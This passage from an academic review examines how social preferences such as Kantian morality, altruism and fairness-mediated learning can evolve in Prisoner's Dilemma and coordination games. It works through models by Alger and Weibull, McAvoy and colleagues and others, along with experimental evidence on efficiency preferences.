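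In other games the moralist does less good than the altruist. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that has the same payoffs as the Battle of the Sexes. In an imagined country, everyone always goes to their own favourite place, so nobody meets and everyone gets 0. A visitor who wants the highest total always goes to the native's favourite place, which gives the native 2 and the visitor 1. A visitor with κ = 1 follows the rule that would be best if both players followed it, which is to choose a place by tossing a coin. This visitor meets the native only half the time, and the total averages 1.5 instead of 3. Even a selfish visitor would go to the native's favourite place, because 1 is better than 0, so the natives would rather meet a selfish visitor than a perfectly moral one.

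### The same behaviour as selection on strategies

If individuals inherit strategies instead of preferences, a strategy x can be stable only if w(x, x) is at least (1 − σ) · w(y, x) + σ · w(y, y) for every alternative y. A moralist with κ = σ makes the same comparison. Alger and Weibull conclude that selection on hidden preferences leads to the same behaviour as selection on strategies, if the moralist has a unique best reply to each stable strategy. The result for random matching is the special case σ = 0.

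As under random matching, a hidden preference affects fitness only through its holder's own actions, and a fixed strategy can produce the same actions. The siblings in the running example cooperate because they are likely to meet their own type, whether they inherit preferences or strategies. A comparison that included assortative matching only for players with preferences would wrongly attribute the effect of matching to preferences.

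The approach explains how people who understand their situation might come to act this way. The stable κ depends on σ and not on the payoffs, so one weight covers every game that people play with the same kind of partner. When preferences were visible, the stable weight on the partner's payoff changed with k. Alger and Weibull infer that paying people to cooperate would change what moralists do but would not make selection favour a lower κ.

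In a single game, selection still cannot separate motives that lead to the same behaviour. With σ = 1/2, as among siblings, unconditional cooperators, efficiency-seekers and moralists with κ = 1/2 all cooperate in the running example and get 2, while a rare defector averages 1.5. Efficiency-seekers, who die out when partners meet at random, can therefore survive here, but so can anyone else who always cooperates.

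Alger and Weibull argue that the same person could be highly moral with relatives and nearly selfish in a market. Among the graduates, this depends on whether they can tell who was in their class. If they cannot, σ is 0.2 and everyone defects in the running example. If they can, a classmate whom a convert meets has a 39% chance of also being a convert, and an outsider has none. The stable degree of morality is then 0.39 towards classmates and 0 towards everyone else, so people cooperate within their class and defect outside it.

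### What if assortment evolves too?

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, lets matching evolve and finds that their main result no longer holds. Behaviour is then unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness, or if it is inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make one player better off and neither worse off.

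In the running example, mutual cooperation fails Newton's first condition and mutual defection fails the second, so neither can last. A simple case suggests why. A rare defector among cooperators gets 3 instead of 2 if it avoids other defectors, and a few cooperators among defectors get close to 2 instead of 0 if they seek each other out. In the coordination game, the better convention meets both conditions and the worse one fails the second.

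This objection is serious for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where assortment sustains cooperation only if defectors cannot avoid one another. How easily they can do so depends on what causes the assortment. It is harder when the cause is kinship, because nobody can choose their siblings, than when it is class, because people can often choose a business partner from another class.

### Competing with one's own type

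Another difficulty is that people who live close together often compete as well as help each other. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, point out that assortment favours cooperation only if partners are more assorted when they interact than when they compete. In the extreme case, the two partners also compete with each other for a single place in the next generation. Two cooperators with payoffs of 2 each have equal chances of getting it, and so do two defectors with 0 each. In a mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator −1, so the defector has the better chance. However large σ is, cooperators never gain from meeting each other. Recognising relatives solves this problem, because people can then help their kin while competing with everybody.

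Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences together explain human morality. Genetic differences between human groups are about as large as those between groups of other primates. People are also unusually good at working out what others want, and they behave morally even towards strangers they have no special connection to. However, cultural differences between human groups are larger than genetic ones, so people could be more assorted in their values than in their genes.

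### Do moralists really beat altruists?

The same critics dispute that selection favours moralists over altruists. In one of their games, both players benefit from the larger of their two efforts. A player who chooses x against y gets 4 · max(x, y) − x². Both working hard is wasteful. Suppose σ is 1/2, in which case no single effort is stable. Moralists with κ = 1/2 spread their choices evenly between 1 and 2 and average 4.33 against each other. Mutants who choose 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability average 4.75 against them, so they can invade. Altruists with α = 1/2 spread their choices evenly between 0 and 3 and average 5 against each other.

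The moralists do badly because they ask what would happen if the partner chose the same effort, whereas two mutants who follow the same lottery often end up with different efforts, which works well in this game. Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theory by letting moralists compare whole lotteries, and no mutant can then get a higher average payoff than these residents. However, every equilibrium among these moralists is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ, so much of the contrast between the two disappears.

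The 2023 paper concludes that moralists never beat altruists when the two differ sharply. This is too strong if altruists have settled on the worse equilibrium. In the coordination game with σ = 0.6, for example, altruists can be stuck at the worse convention, where moralists can invade them. Akdeniz and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that mutants can invade any equilibrium of altruists that moralists would not play.

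### Repairing the proof

Alger and Weibull (2016) extended the theory to groups of any finite size. In *Evolution and Kantian morality* (2022), they corrected a mistake in their claim that all preferences leading to other behaviour are unstable. The original proof assumed that the residents have exactly one equilibrium strategy and the moralists at least one, but some games have none.

Their counterexample is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which each player gets 1 for a tie, 0 for a loss and somewhat less than 2 for a win. Moralists with κ = σ, for any σ strictly between 0 and 1, dislike randomising, because two people who randomise average less than 1. But if everyone plays Rock, a moralist prefers Paper, if everyone plays Paper, a moralist prefers Scissors, and if everyone plays Scissors, a moralist prefers Rock, so there is no equilibrium. Under the theorem, the same moralists were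 then both stable and unstable. They counted as stable because the definition requires residents to do better than mutants in every equilibrium, which is trivially true when there are none. Akdeniz and colleagues call this a loophole.

The corrected theorem adds conditions on payoffs and preferences that guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Under these conditions, residents who share no equilibrium strategy with the moralists are unstable, and moralists are among the mutants that can invade them. The running example meets the conditions, so the correction doesn't change its threshold of 1/3.

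### Assortment with visible preferences

Preferences do make a difference once partners can see them. According to Akdeniz and colleagues, Alger and Weibull showed in 2012 that altruism can then evolve, and that its degree depends on assortment and on whether efforts reinforce each other.

The effort game shows how the two influences combine. Suppose all residents put a weight α on their partner's payoff, and let r be the amount by which a resident raises effort for each extra unit of the partner's. Residents stop where one more unit of their own effort loses them α times what a unit of their partner's effort is worth. A mutant who is slightly more altruistic and meets a resident therefore loses α and gains r for each extra unit. If the partner is another mutant, both raise their effort by a further 1 + r, and each unit is worth 1 − α to each of them. The population is stable when the gains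 and losses balance:

(1 − σ)(r − α) + σ(1 + r)(1 − α) = 0, which gives α = (σ + r)/(1 + σr).

With random matching, the stable weight is r, as before. If partners do not respond to each other, it is σ. The table gives the stable weight and, in brackets, the average fitness, with m = 1. For hidden preferences, the weight can be read as either α or κ.

| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching, hidden | 0 (0.444) | 0 (0.160) |
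| Random matching, visible | 0.33 (0.469) | −0.20 (0.156) |
| σ = 1/4, hidden | 0.25 (0.463) | 0.25 (0.163) |
| σ = 1/4, visible | 0.59 (0.485) | 0 (0.160) |
| Best possible | (0.500) | (0.167) |

The rows for hidden preferences also show the outcome of selection on fixed efforts. When efforts reinforce each other, visible preferences add to the effect of assortment and bring fitness closer to the best possible. When efforts interfere with each other and preferences are visible, the advantage of spite exactly cancels the effect of assortment at σ = 1/4, and people are worse off than with hidden preferences. These figures cover preferences that differ only in the weight they put on the partner's payoff, so mutants who use a secret handshake could still destabilise the outcomes with visible preferences.

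## When preferences evolve in repeated games

By the folk theorem, cooperation in repeated games does not require preferences that differ from fitness. Such preferences may still affect which equilibrium two players reach, because players have to find an equilibrium by adjusting to each other, and they keep only the adjustments that serve their preferences.

### How selfish learners get stuck

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models selection on the rules by which players learn. In the short run, two players meet repeatedly, and each revises their strategy according to a fixed learning rule. In the long run, learning rules spread according to the fitness they bring.

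A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. To revise it, a player considers a nearby strategy, whose probabilities differ from the current ones by at most 0.1, and adopts it if it would serve the player's objective better against the partner's present strategy. A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff.

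In the main example, a player who gives loses 1 and the partner gains 2, and the game has a 99.9% chance of continuing after each round. Players start with random strategies. Of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and nearly all the others in mutual defection.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a condition that helps to explain this for strategies that depend only on the partner's last move. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects. Each time the learner cooperates instead of defecting, it loses c and raises the partner's chance of giving b in return by p − q. Cooperating more therefore benefits the learner only if p − q is above c/b, which is 1/2 in this game and again 1/3 in the running example.

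For a randomly chosen partner, p and q are equal on average, so most selfish learners start by cooperating less. Once both players always defect, p − q is 0 and neither can gain by changing.

### Caring about the total and the gap

McAvoy and colleagues compare selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. At each revision, a team learner tries either to raise the sum of both players' payoffs or to narrow the gap between them. If the payoffs per round are equal, it always tries to raise the sum. In the main example, it does so 61% of the time if the gap is 0.1, but only 1% of the time if the gap is 0.3.

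When a team learner plays against a selfish learner, more than 99% of pairs end up cooperating. This works even if both start by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never leave.

Suppose the team learner in such a pair begins to cooperate in 9% of rounds. It loses 0.09 per round and its partner gains 0.18. The sum of their payoffs rises, so the learner accepts the change. The gap between their payoffs is now 0.27, so the learner nearly always tries to equalise payoffs in its next revisions, and it cooperates less. Further revisions also change how it responds to the partner's moves. Eventually it rewards cooperation so much more than defection that the selfish partner does better by cooperating, and from then on both payoffs rise.

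Learners need both objectives, the sum of payoffs and equality. Those who care only about the sum tend to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploit most of them. Those who care only about equality get equal payoffs, but often through a lot of defection. If a learner combines equality with its own payoff instead of the sum, the results resemble those of two selfish learners.

The selfish partner does not need to see the team learner's preferences, because it responds to the strategy it experiences round after round. The commitment effect, which depended on visible preferences in one-shot games, can therefore work through behaviour alone in repeated games. However, the team learner does need to know its partner's payoffs.

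### Which learning rule spreads

To find out which learning rule selection favours, McAvoy and colleagues estimate the average payoff of each kind of learner against each kind of partner after a given number of revisions, then let the more successful rule spread. In the main example, selfish learning wins if selection acts after fewer than about 20 revisions, because the team learner has mostly given without return by then. Between about 20 and 60 revisions, whichever rule is already common wins. After more than about 60, team learning takes over, even from a starting share of 0.1%.

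The next table covers all eight games in the study. It lists the payoffs for mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection, in that order. Here an outcome is efficient if it maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, which in some games requires them to take turns.

| Game | Payoffs | Efficient, two selfish learners | Efficient, one team learner | Winner after long learning |
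|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% | Team |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% | Team |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% | Team |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% | Team |
| Stag Hunt, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% | Team |
| Snowdrift | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% | Team |
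| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% | Almost a tie |
| Hero | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% | Almost a tie |

In the Snowdrift games, a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating than by defecting too. The Hero game resembles the Battle of the Sexes because the two players do best when they act differently but disagree about who should do what.

In every game studied, a selfish learner gets at least as much as the team learner it is paired with. But in the first game, a rare team learner gets nearly 1 per round with almost everyone it meets, while selfish residents get about 0.06 with each other. This advantage is much larger than that of a secret handshake, so André's objection to such mutants doesn't apply. Selection weakens once nearly everyone is a team learner, because the few remaining selfish learners also get nearly 1 when their partners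 lead them to cooperate.

Team learning helps less when a lone cooperator lowers the total payoff. In the second game, two defectors get 6 together, while a cooperator and a defector get 5. A team learner therefore has no reason to start cooperating with a defector, and players cannot leave mutual defection under any combination of the two learning rules. Team learning helps only by making them less likely to reach it. People who want efficiency have the same problem when they are in the worse of two conventions, because switching alone lowers the total.

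Selection does not favour fairness for its own sake. In the Hero game, selfish learners always reach the highest total payoff, but they share it equally in only 32% of runs, compared with more than 99% when one learner is a team learner. This fairer sharing does not help team learning spread, because the spread of a rule depends only on its average payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues note that in all their examples, the payoffs that two team learners reach are also equilibrium payoffs for two selfish players. The social objective makes players more likely to find a good equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the cooperative equilibrium exists only if preferences differ from fitness.

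They also suggest that their results could help design objectives for artificial learners, where selfish learning is a standard starting point. A rival method lets a program anticipate how its partner will learn, but this requires a lot of information about the partner.

The study leaves out players who inherit a repeated-game strategy and never revise it, an important kind of competitor. A selfish learner does best by cooperating with an inherited tit-for-tat player, just as with a team learner, so selection on strategies could have the same effect. Some fixed strategies would do even better against selfish learners, as an experiment with people illustrates.

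### People against a fixed opponent

McAvoy and colleagues reanalyse data from 60 biology students, each of whom played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that the opponent was a computer program. Each player got €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got €0.50 and the cooperator nothing. The most extortionate program was designed to gain three times as much as the student, relative to the payoff for mutual defection. The most generous one lost three times as much as the student, relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

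Students earned the most from either program by always cooperating. The table gives the average payoffs per round that follow from the programs' rules.

| | Student's payoff | Program's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperating with the extortionate program | €0.19 | €0.37 |
| Always defecting against it | €0.10 | €0.10 |
| Always cooperating with the generous program | €0.30 | €0.30 |
| Always defecting against it | €0.22 | €0.07 |

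Selfish learners should come to cooperate with both the generous and the extortionate program. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31% of the time with each. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one. Simulated team learners cooperated fully with the generous program but not with the extortionate one. With milder versions of the two programs, the difference in cooperation was smaller and not statistically significant.

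The results rule out simple selfish learning, but they don't show that the students cared about fairness. A selfish person who thinks the opponent can learn may also refuse to cooperate, hoping for better terms. When people knew they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared, which fits both explanations.

An inherited extortionate strategy could also earn €0.37 among selfish learners, more than the €0.30 each that two cooperators get. Team learners would resist it better, because their concern for equality stops them from cooperating fully on such unequal terms.

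### Rewards that evolve

Learners in that model judge whether a new strategy would serve them better, but many animals learn by simply repeating what felt good. Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, ask which feelings would evolve in such animals if they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each player inherits four numbers, which are its feelings about the four possible outcomes of a round. Positive numbers are rewards and negative numbers are punishments. After each round, the player adds the number for that outcome to the value it attaches to the action it took, with less weight in later rounds. It usually chooses the action with the higher value. Its fitness depends on the material payoffs.

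A pair can settle on an outcome only if neither player finds it punishing. The main analysis compares four types.

| Type | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Reward | Punishment | Reward | Neutral |
| Other-regarding | Reward | Reward | Punishment | Punishment |
| Selfish | Punishment | Punishment | Reward | Reward |
| Manipulator | Reward | Punishment | Reward | Punishment |

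The realistic type's feelings have the same signs as its material payoffs, yet two realistic players sometimes learn to cooperate. Players update the value they assign to an action only when they take it, so a rewarding habit can persist even though another action would bring more reward. Against a selfish partner, a realistic player learns to defect. Realistic players can therefore always invade a selfish population, even though they have no concern for others.

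Every other type can invade a population made up only of other-regarding players. With the payoffs of the running example, other-regarding players can invade a realistic population if 3x − 1 is greater than 2y, where x is the chance that a realistic and an other-regarding player learn to cooperate, and y is the chance that two realistic players do. If y is 1/2, x must be above 2/3. Other-regarding players can therefore invade only if realistic players are more likely to learn to cooperate with them than with each other.

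Manipulators always learn to cooperate with each other, and each earns a payoff of 2. Against a constant defector, they dislike both possible outcomes, being exploited and mutual defection, and switch between them. If they cooperate with probability z, the defector earns 3z on average, so manipulators resist invasion if z is below 2/3. This holds if they dislike being exploited more than half as much as they dislike mutual defection.

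Several types can also coexist. Depending on the parameters, a stable mixture contains either realistic and other-regarding players, with or without selfish players, or realistic players, manipulators and selfish players. Every mixture includes realistic players, and other-regarding players persist only alongside them.

Dridi and Akçay then let how rewarding each of the four outcomes feels evolve in simulations with 150 rounds per pair. As the benefit of cooperation rises relative to its cost, types that enjoy mutual cooperation but dislike being exploited become more common, and so does cooperation. Purely selfish types still account for 15–20% of the time at every ratio. On average, mutual defection evolves to feel the most rewarding, although it ranks third in fitness. A type that finds mutual defection rewarding quickly learns to defect against selfish partners, which protects it.

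With 50 rounds the results are much the same, but with only 10, selfish types are the most common at every ratio because conditional types don't have time to learn to defect against them. Team learners also need enough time to learn before selection acts.

In further simulations, feelings depend on both players' payoffs. When the benefit is small relative to the cost, players come to dislike their partner's success. Above a threshold benefit-to-cost ratio, they come to value outcomes in which both do well. Mutual defection becomes rarer, but mutual cooperation does not become more common. Instead, one player more often gives while the other takes. Evolved concern for others therefore doesn't guarantee that players reach the efficient equilibrium.

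### When the last round is known

If all players are selfish and know which round is the last, they defect throughout, so preferences can make cooperation possible as well as help players choose among equilibria. Guttman (2003) studies a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two types in *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity*. Opportunists care only about material payoffs, while reciprocators prefer joint cooperation to exploiting their partner. In the only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators always cooperate, and opportunists cooperate until the last stage.

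Opportunists cooperate to keep a profitable relationship going, which Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls instrumental reciprocity. Reciprocators are intrinsically reciprocal, so they return kindness even when this lowers their own material payoff. Their presence gives opportunists a reason to cooperate, because a partner who might cooperate to the end is worth keeping.

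Selection on strategies alone gives a different result. In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989), some cooperation can survive for a long time, but defectors eventually exploit it out of existence.

However, preferences alone don't explain why reciprocators persist. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so if types are hidden and partners meet at random, an opportunist who defects only at the end does better than a reciprocator, by 1 in the running example. Both types share the gains from earlier rounds, so those gains don't offset the opportunist's lead, even if they are much larger. To survive, reciprocators need another advantage, such as partial visibility or assortment.

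### Selfish learners who do find cooperation

When the number of rounds is open-ended, the case for social objectives depends on how badly selfish learners do, which varies with how they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulate 2,500 selfish learners who all play each other, then revise simultaneously, each taking a small step in the direction that most increases its own payoff. Giving reduces the giver's payoff by half of what the recipient gains, as in the main example of McAvoy and colleagues. If all learn at the same speed, they end up always defecting. If their speeds vary widely around the same average, they approach generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives a defection about half of the time, and their payoffs are close to the highest possible.

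In both cases, learners first become less forgiving, because their partners on average don't reward cooperation enough. Soon almost nobody forgives a defection, so p − q is close to p. Slow learners have changed little by then, and many still reliably return cooperation. If there are enough of them, cooperating becomes worthwhile and the others begin to cooperate. Everyone then becomes more forgiving until p − q falls to 1/2, where more generosity would no longer benefit them.

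How long partners stay together also matters. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin find that selfish learners typically fail to reach the best outcome in fixed pairs, but can reach it in a large population where any two meet only briefly. In the simulations of selection on strategies, large populations of imitators who care only about their own payoffs also reached nearly full cooperation.

Selection can act on how players learn as well as on what they want. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), the evolving trait is how strongly learners respond to payoff differences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection favours ever greater sensitivity, while in a Stag Hunt the population splits into different kinds of learners.

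The 6% success rate of selfish learners therefore applies to isolated pairs who take small steps, not to selfish learning in general. Where selfish learners already cooperate, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's varied population, a team learner has little left to gain, so selection for its social objectives should be weak.

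## Whether people's one-shot cooperation shows a taste for efficiency

The models so far show which preferences could spread under given conditions, while experiments show which ones people have. We can't identify someone's motive just from their cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because it can come from a wish for equal payoffs or a sense of duty, as well as from the motives discussed earlier. To tell these motives apart, many experimenters let one person decide how much money everybody gets.

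### What people give up for a larger total

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. A hundred units of payoff were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley. The table covers games in which one person chose between two outcomes and the other person made no choice. The chooser's payoff comes first in each pair.

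| Outcome if the chooser doesn't give | Outcome if the chooser gives | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | 400 and 750 | 69% |
| 400 and 400 | 375 and 750 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 600 and 300 | 500 and 700 | 33% |
| 700 and 200 | 600 and 600 | 73% |

Efficiency-seekers would give in every row, because giving always raises the total. The third row suggests that at most a third of the participants were efficiency-seekers. In the last two rows, choosers could give up 100 so that the other person gained 400. Someone with a fixed weight on the other's payoff would give in both rows or in neither, but participants were far more willing to give when doing so didn't leave them behind. The groups were small, though, with 36 people in the third row and 22 in the fourth, and they came from different cities.

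Charness and Rabin estimated the weights on each player's payoff that best fit the decisions across their two-player games. On average, people who were ahead put a weight of 0.42 on the other player's payoff and 0.58 on their own, while people who were behind put almost no weight on the other's.

In the running example, these weights describe a conditional cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator gives this player 3 and the partner −1, which is worth 0.58 × 3 − 0.42, or about 1.3, while mutual cooperation is worth 2. If the partner defects, cooperating leaves the player behind with −1, so defecting is better. The player cooperates if the partner's chance of cooperating is above about 60%. In the theory of visible preferences, a mutant who cooperates only when that chance is at least 90% could exploit this player.

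The participants also reacted to what the other person had done. Some faced the choice in the second row only because the other person had turned down an outcome of 550 each. In that case, the share who gave fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. An efficiency-seeker would have ignored the other person's earlier move, because giving still raised the total by the same amount.

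In an experiment with the running example's exchange rate, James Cox gave two people $10 each and let one send any part of their $10 to the other, tripling whatever was sent. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, report that 63% of the senders sent something, but only 13% sent the whole $10, as an efficiency-seeker would. Their survey also covers an experiment in which James Andreoni and John Miller varied the price of giving. About 22% of the participants with consistent choices behaved roughly as if a dollar for the other person were worth as much as a dollar for themselves, 47% were closest to self-interest, and 30% tended to equalise payoffs.

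### A dispute over economics students

Results also depend on who takes part. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked economics students in Berlin to choose among three ways of dividing money between themselves and two others. In one treatment the chooser always got 4 marks, and the others got 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Of the 30 students in this treatment, 60% chose the largest total and 33% chose the most equal division.

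In another treatment, 77% of the students took 7 marks instead of 9, which raised the payoffs of the other two people by 6 and 4 marks. But when the division with the largest total gave the poorest person the least, only 27% chose it, and 53% chose the division that gave the poorest person the most. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that concern for the total, concern for the poorest and self-interest together explain most of the choices, and that a dislike of inequality adds little.

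Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, repeated the treatment in which the chooser gets 4 marks, using the same payoff numbers and a wider range of people. The non-economists in Zurich included bank employees without a college education, who chose much as the students did.

| Group | Participants | Largest total | Most equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
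| Economics students, Berlin | 30 | 60% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Students of law and medicine, and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

Fehr and colleagues suggest that people who value efficiency are more likely to study economics, and that the first semester teaches students to value it. That teaching can't explain much of the Berlin result, because those students were only in their second or third week of classes. Political views made no difference in Zurich, but women were about ten percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal division.

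In their survey, Engelmann and Strobel accept that efficiency may matter less to non-economists, but point out that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants weren't economics students. Half of them gave up 25 to raise the other person's payoff by 350, about the same share as in Barcelona, where most participants studied economics or business. The survey also covers ten similar games by Linda Kamas and Anne Preston, in which gender seems to account for most of the difference between fields of study. About 25% of Kamas and Preston's participants consistently cared about the total payoff and the poorest person's payoff, 27% consistently avoided inequality and 14% were consistently selfish. The rest fitted none of these types.

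The preferences people show in such choices may not carry over to games in which both players act. Fehr and colleagues had some economics students first play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The share who then chose the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in the treatment above and by 25 in a similar one. They suspect that the ultimatum game led players to see each other as opponents, but say that other experiments need to confirm this.

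### Motives for cooperating

Experimenters can study why people cooperate by comparing what the same person does in a game and in a simple choice. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2019), in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, made this comparison online with 436 people, using a Stag Hunt. The safe action always paid 25 cents. Cooperating paid 40 cents if the partner also cooperated and 5 cents otherwise.

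Each participant then chose between 13 cents each for three people, including themselves, and a division in which one of the others got 23 cents instead. Half of the participants saw the larger total labelled "be generous" and the equal division labelled "be ungenerous". The others saw the larger total labelled "be unfair" and the equal division labelled "be fair". Under the first pair of labels, 83% chose the larger total, compared with 38% under the second.

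Cooperators should have favoured whichever option had the approving label if they wanted to do the right thing, or the option with the larger total under either label if they wanted efficiency. Capraro and David Rand had found the first pattern for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in earlier work with this method.

In the Stag Hunt, the evidence for a taste for efficiency came from only one pair of labels. When the larger total was labelled "unfair", 73% of those who chose it had cooperated, compared with 59% of those who chose equality. When it was labelled "generous", the figures were 61% and 63%. Capraro and colleagues argue that someone who chooses a larger total despite the label "unfair" must value efficiency strongly. This is plausible, but the gap across both pairs of labels is small (65% against 60%), so the title of their paper is too strong.

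Beliefs also matter in a Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, a selfish player does better by cooperating if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 57%, and an efficiency-seeker if it is above 29%. The preference therefore changes the choices only of people who put that chance between 29% and 57%. Since 63% cooperated, cooperating earned 27 cents on average, and a selfish player with accurate beliefs would also have cooperated. A general preference for efficiency should lead to cooperation in both games, so finding one in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be a puzzle.

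In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compare six utility functions on the same people's choices. In the experiment, which they also describe in a 2017 working paper, players move one after the other. Each participant chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. To account for beliefs, the experimenters also asked participants how they expected others to reply.

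This design can separate motives that look alike when players move simultaneously. In the running example, a selfish first mover cooperates if they think the chance that the partner will return the gift is above 1/3, so a cooperative first move reveals little about motive unless the experimenter knows the player's beliefs. A second mover already knows what the partner did. Efficiency-seekers then cooperate even with a defector, while conditional cooperators only return cooperation. The six functions differed clearly in how well they explained behaviour, even after correcting for their number of adjustable parameters.

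### Generosity from uncertainty about the next meeting

All these experiments rely on participants acting as though they will never meet again, but evolution may have produced people who don't fully do so. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulate agents who can't be sure whether an encounter is one-shot or repeated.

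Each simulation has 500 agents and runs for 10,000 generations. Agents meet in random pairs, some for one round and some for many, and see an imperfect cue to which kind of encounter they are in. They can either play tit-for-tat or always defect. Agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, regardless of what they believed about the encounter.

In the first set of simulations, agents correctly infer which kind of encounter is more likely, and selection acts on how they respond to this belief. Each agent inherits a probability of cooperating when it believes the encounter is one-shot. This probability starts near zero, the best value according to standard theory.

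In the example that Delton and colleagues report in most detail, giving costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, as in the running example, and half of the encounters are one-shot. Suppose repeated encounters last five rounds on average. An agent who gives in a one-shot encounter loses 1. An agent who defects at the start of a repeated encounter gets 3 once instead of about 10 in total, a loss of about 7. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the encounter is repeated and the partner will cooperate is above 1/8. In general, with n rounds on average, this chance must be above 1/(2(n − 1)).

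| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average rounds if repeated | Chance needed for cooperation | Evolved cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In the last row, the chance of being wrong is just above the minimum, which may be why the agents cooperate in only about half of their choices.

In the second set, agents always act on their beliefs, and selection acts on how much evidence they need before they believe that an encounter is one-shot. They evolve to need strong evidence, and with benefits of the same size, they cooperate in about 60% of encounters that are in fact one-shot and defect in only 1% of repeated ones.

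Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each kind, with one-shot encounters making up between 10% and 90% of the total. When generosity failed to evolve, it was usually because cooperation was not worthwhile even in repeated encounters. The result also held when agents defected by mistake 5% of the time and retaliated permanently, although cooperation fell substantially when 90% of encounters were one-shot.

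The model explains how reciprocity spills over into one-shot encounters, but not how it begins. The agents start out cooperating whenever they believe that an encounter is repeated, and if they didn't, a gift would never bring a return. They also can't inherit unconditional cooperation, so the drift that undermines tit-for-tat can't occur. The figures in the table depend on the further simplification that agents in the first set treat a 51% chance that an encounter is one-shot the same as a 99.9% chance. If they could tell the difference, they would defect at 99.9%, because a 0.1% chance of further rounds is far below the minimum for cooperation.

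Experimenters tell participants that the game is one-shot, and most participants say they believe it, which is a problem for the explanation. Delton and colleagues reply that the mental processes that produce people's statements can differ from those that guide their choices. They cite experiments in which generosity fell when the procedure made anonymity obvious and rose when participants saw stylised pictures of eyes.

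### Not checking whether anyone will return the favour

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) offer another strategic explanation in *Cooperate without looking*, in which people ignore the chance of repetition because others trust them more when they do. In their game, one player can check how tempting defection is before choosing whether to cooperate, and the partner sees whether the player checked.

Suppose cooperation brings the player 1 per round and the game continues with 80% probability, so the relationship is worth 5. Defecting brings 2 in 60% of rounds and 8 in the others. Someone who checks the payoff from defecting before choosing will defect when it is 8, but someone who never checks expects only 4.4 from defecting and so does better by cooperating. If defection does enough harm, the partner therefore does best to leave anyone who checks. In a variant of the model, checking reveals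 how likely further rounds are, and people who don't check also cooperate in encounters that turn out to be one-shot.

This resembles the commitment that visible preferences provide, because the partner responds to how the player decides. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people show that they are deliberating by hesitating, and sometimes by blushing or stammering. As with visible preferences, someone who could hide these signs would gain by checking secretly.

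### Which observations would separate the explanations

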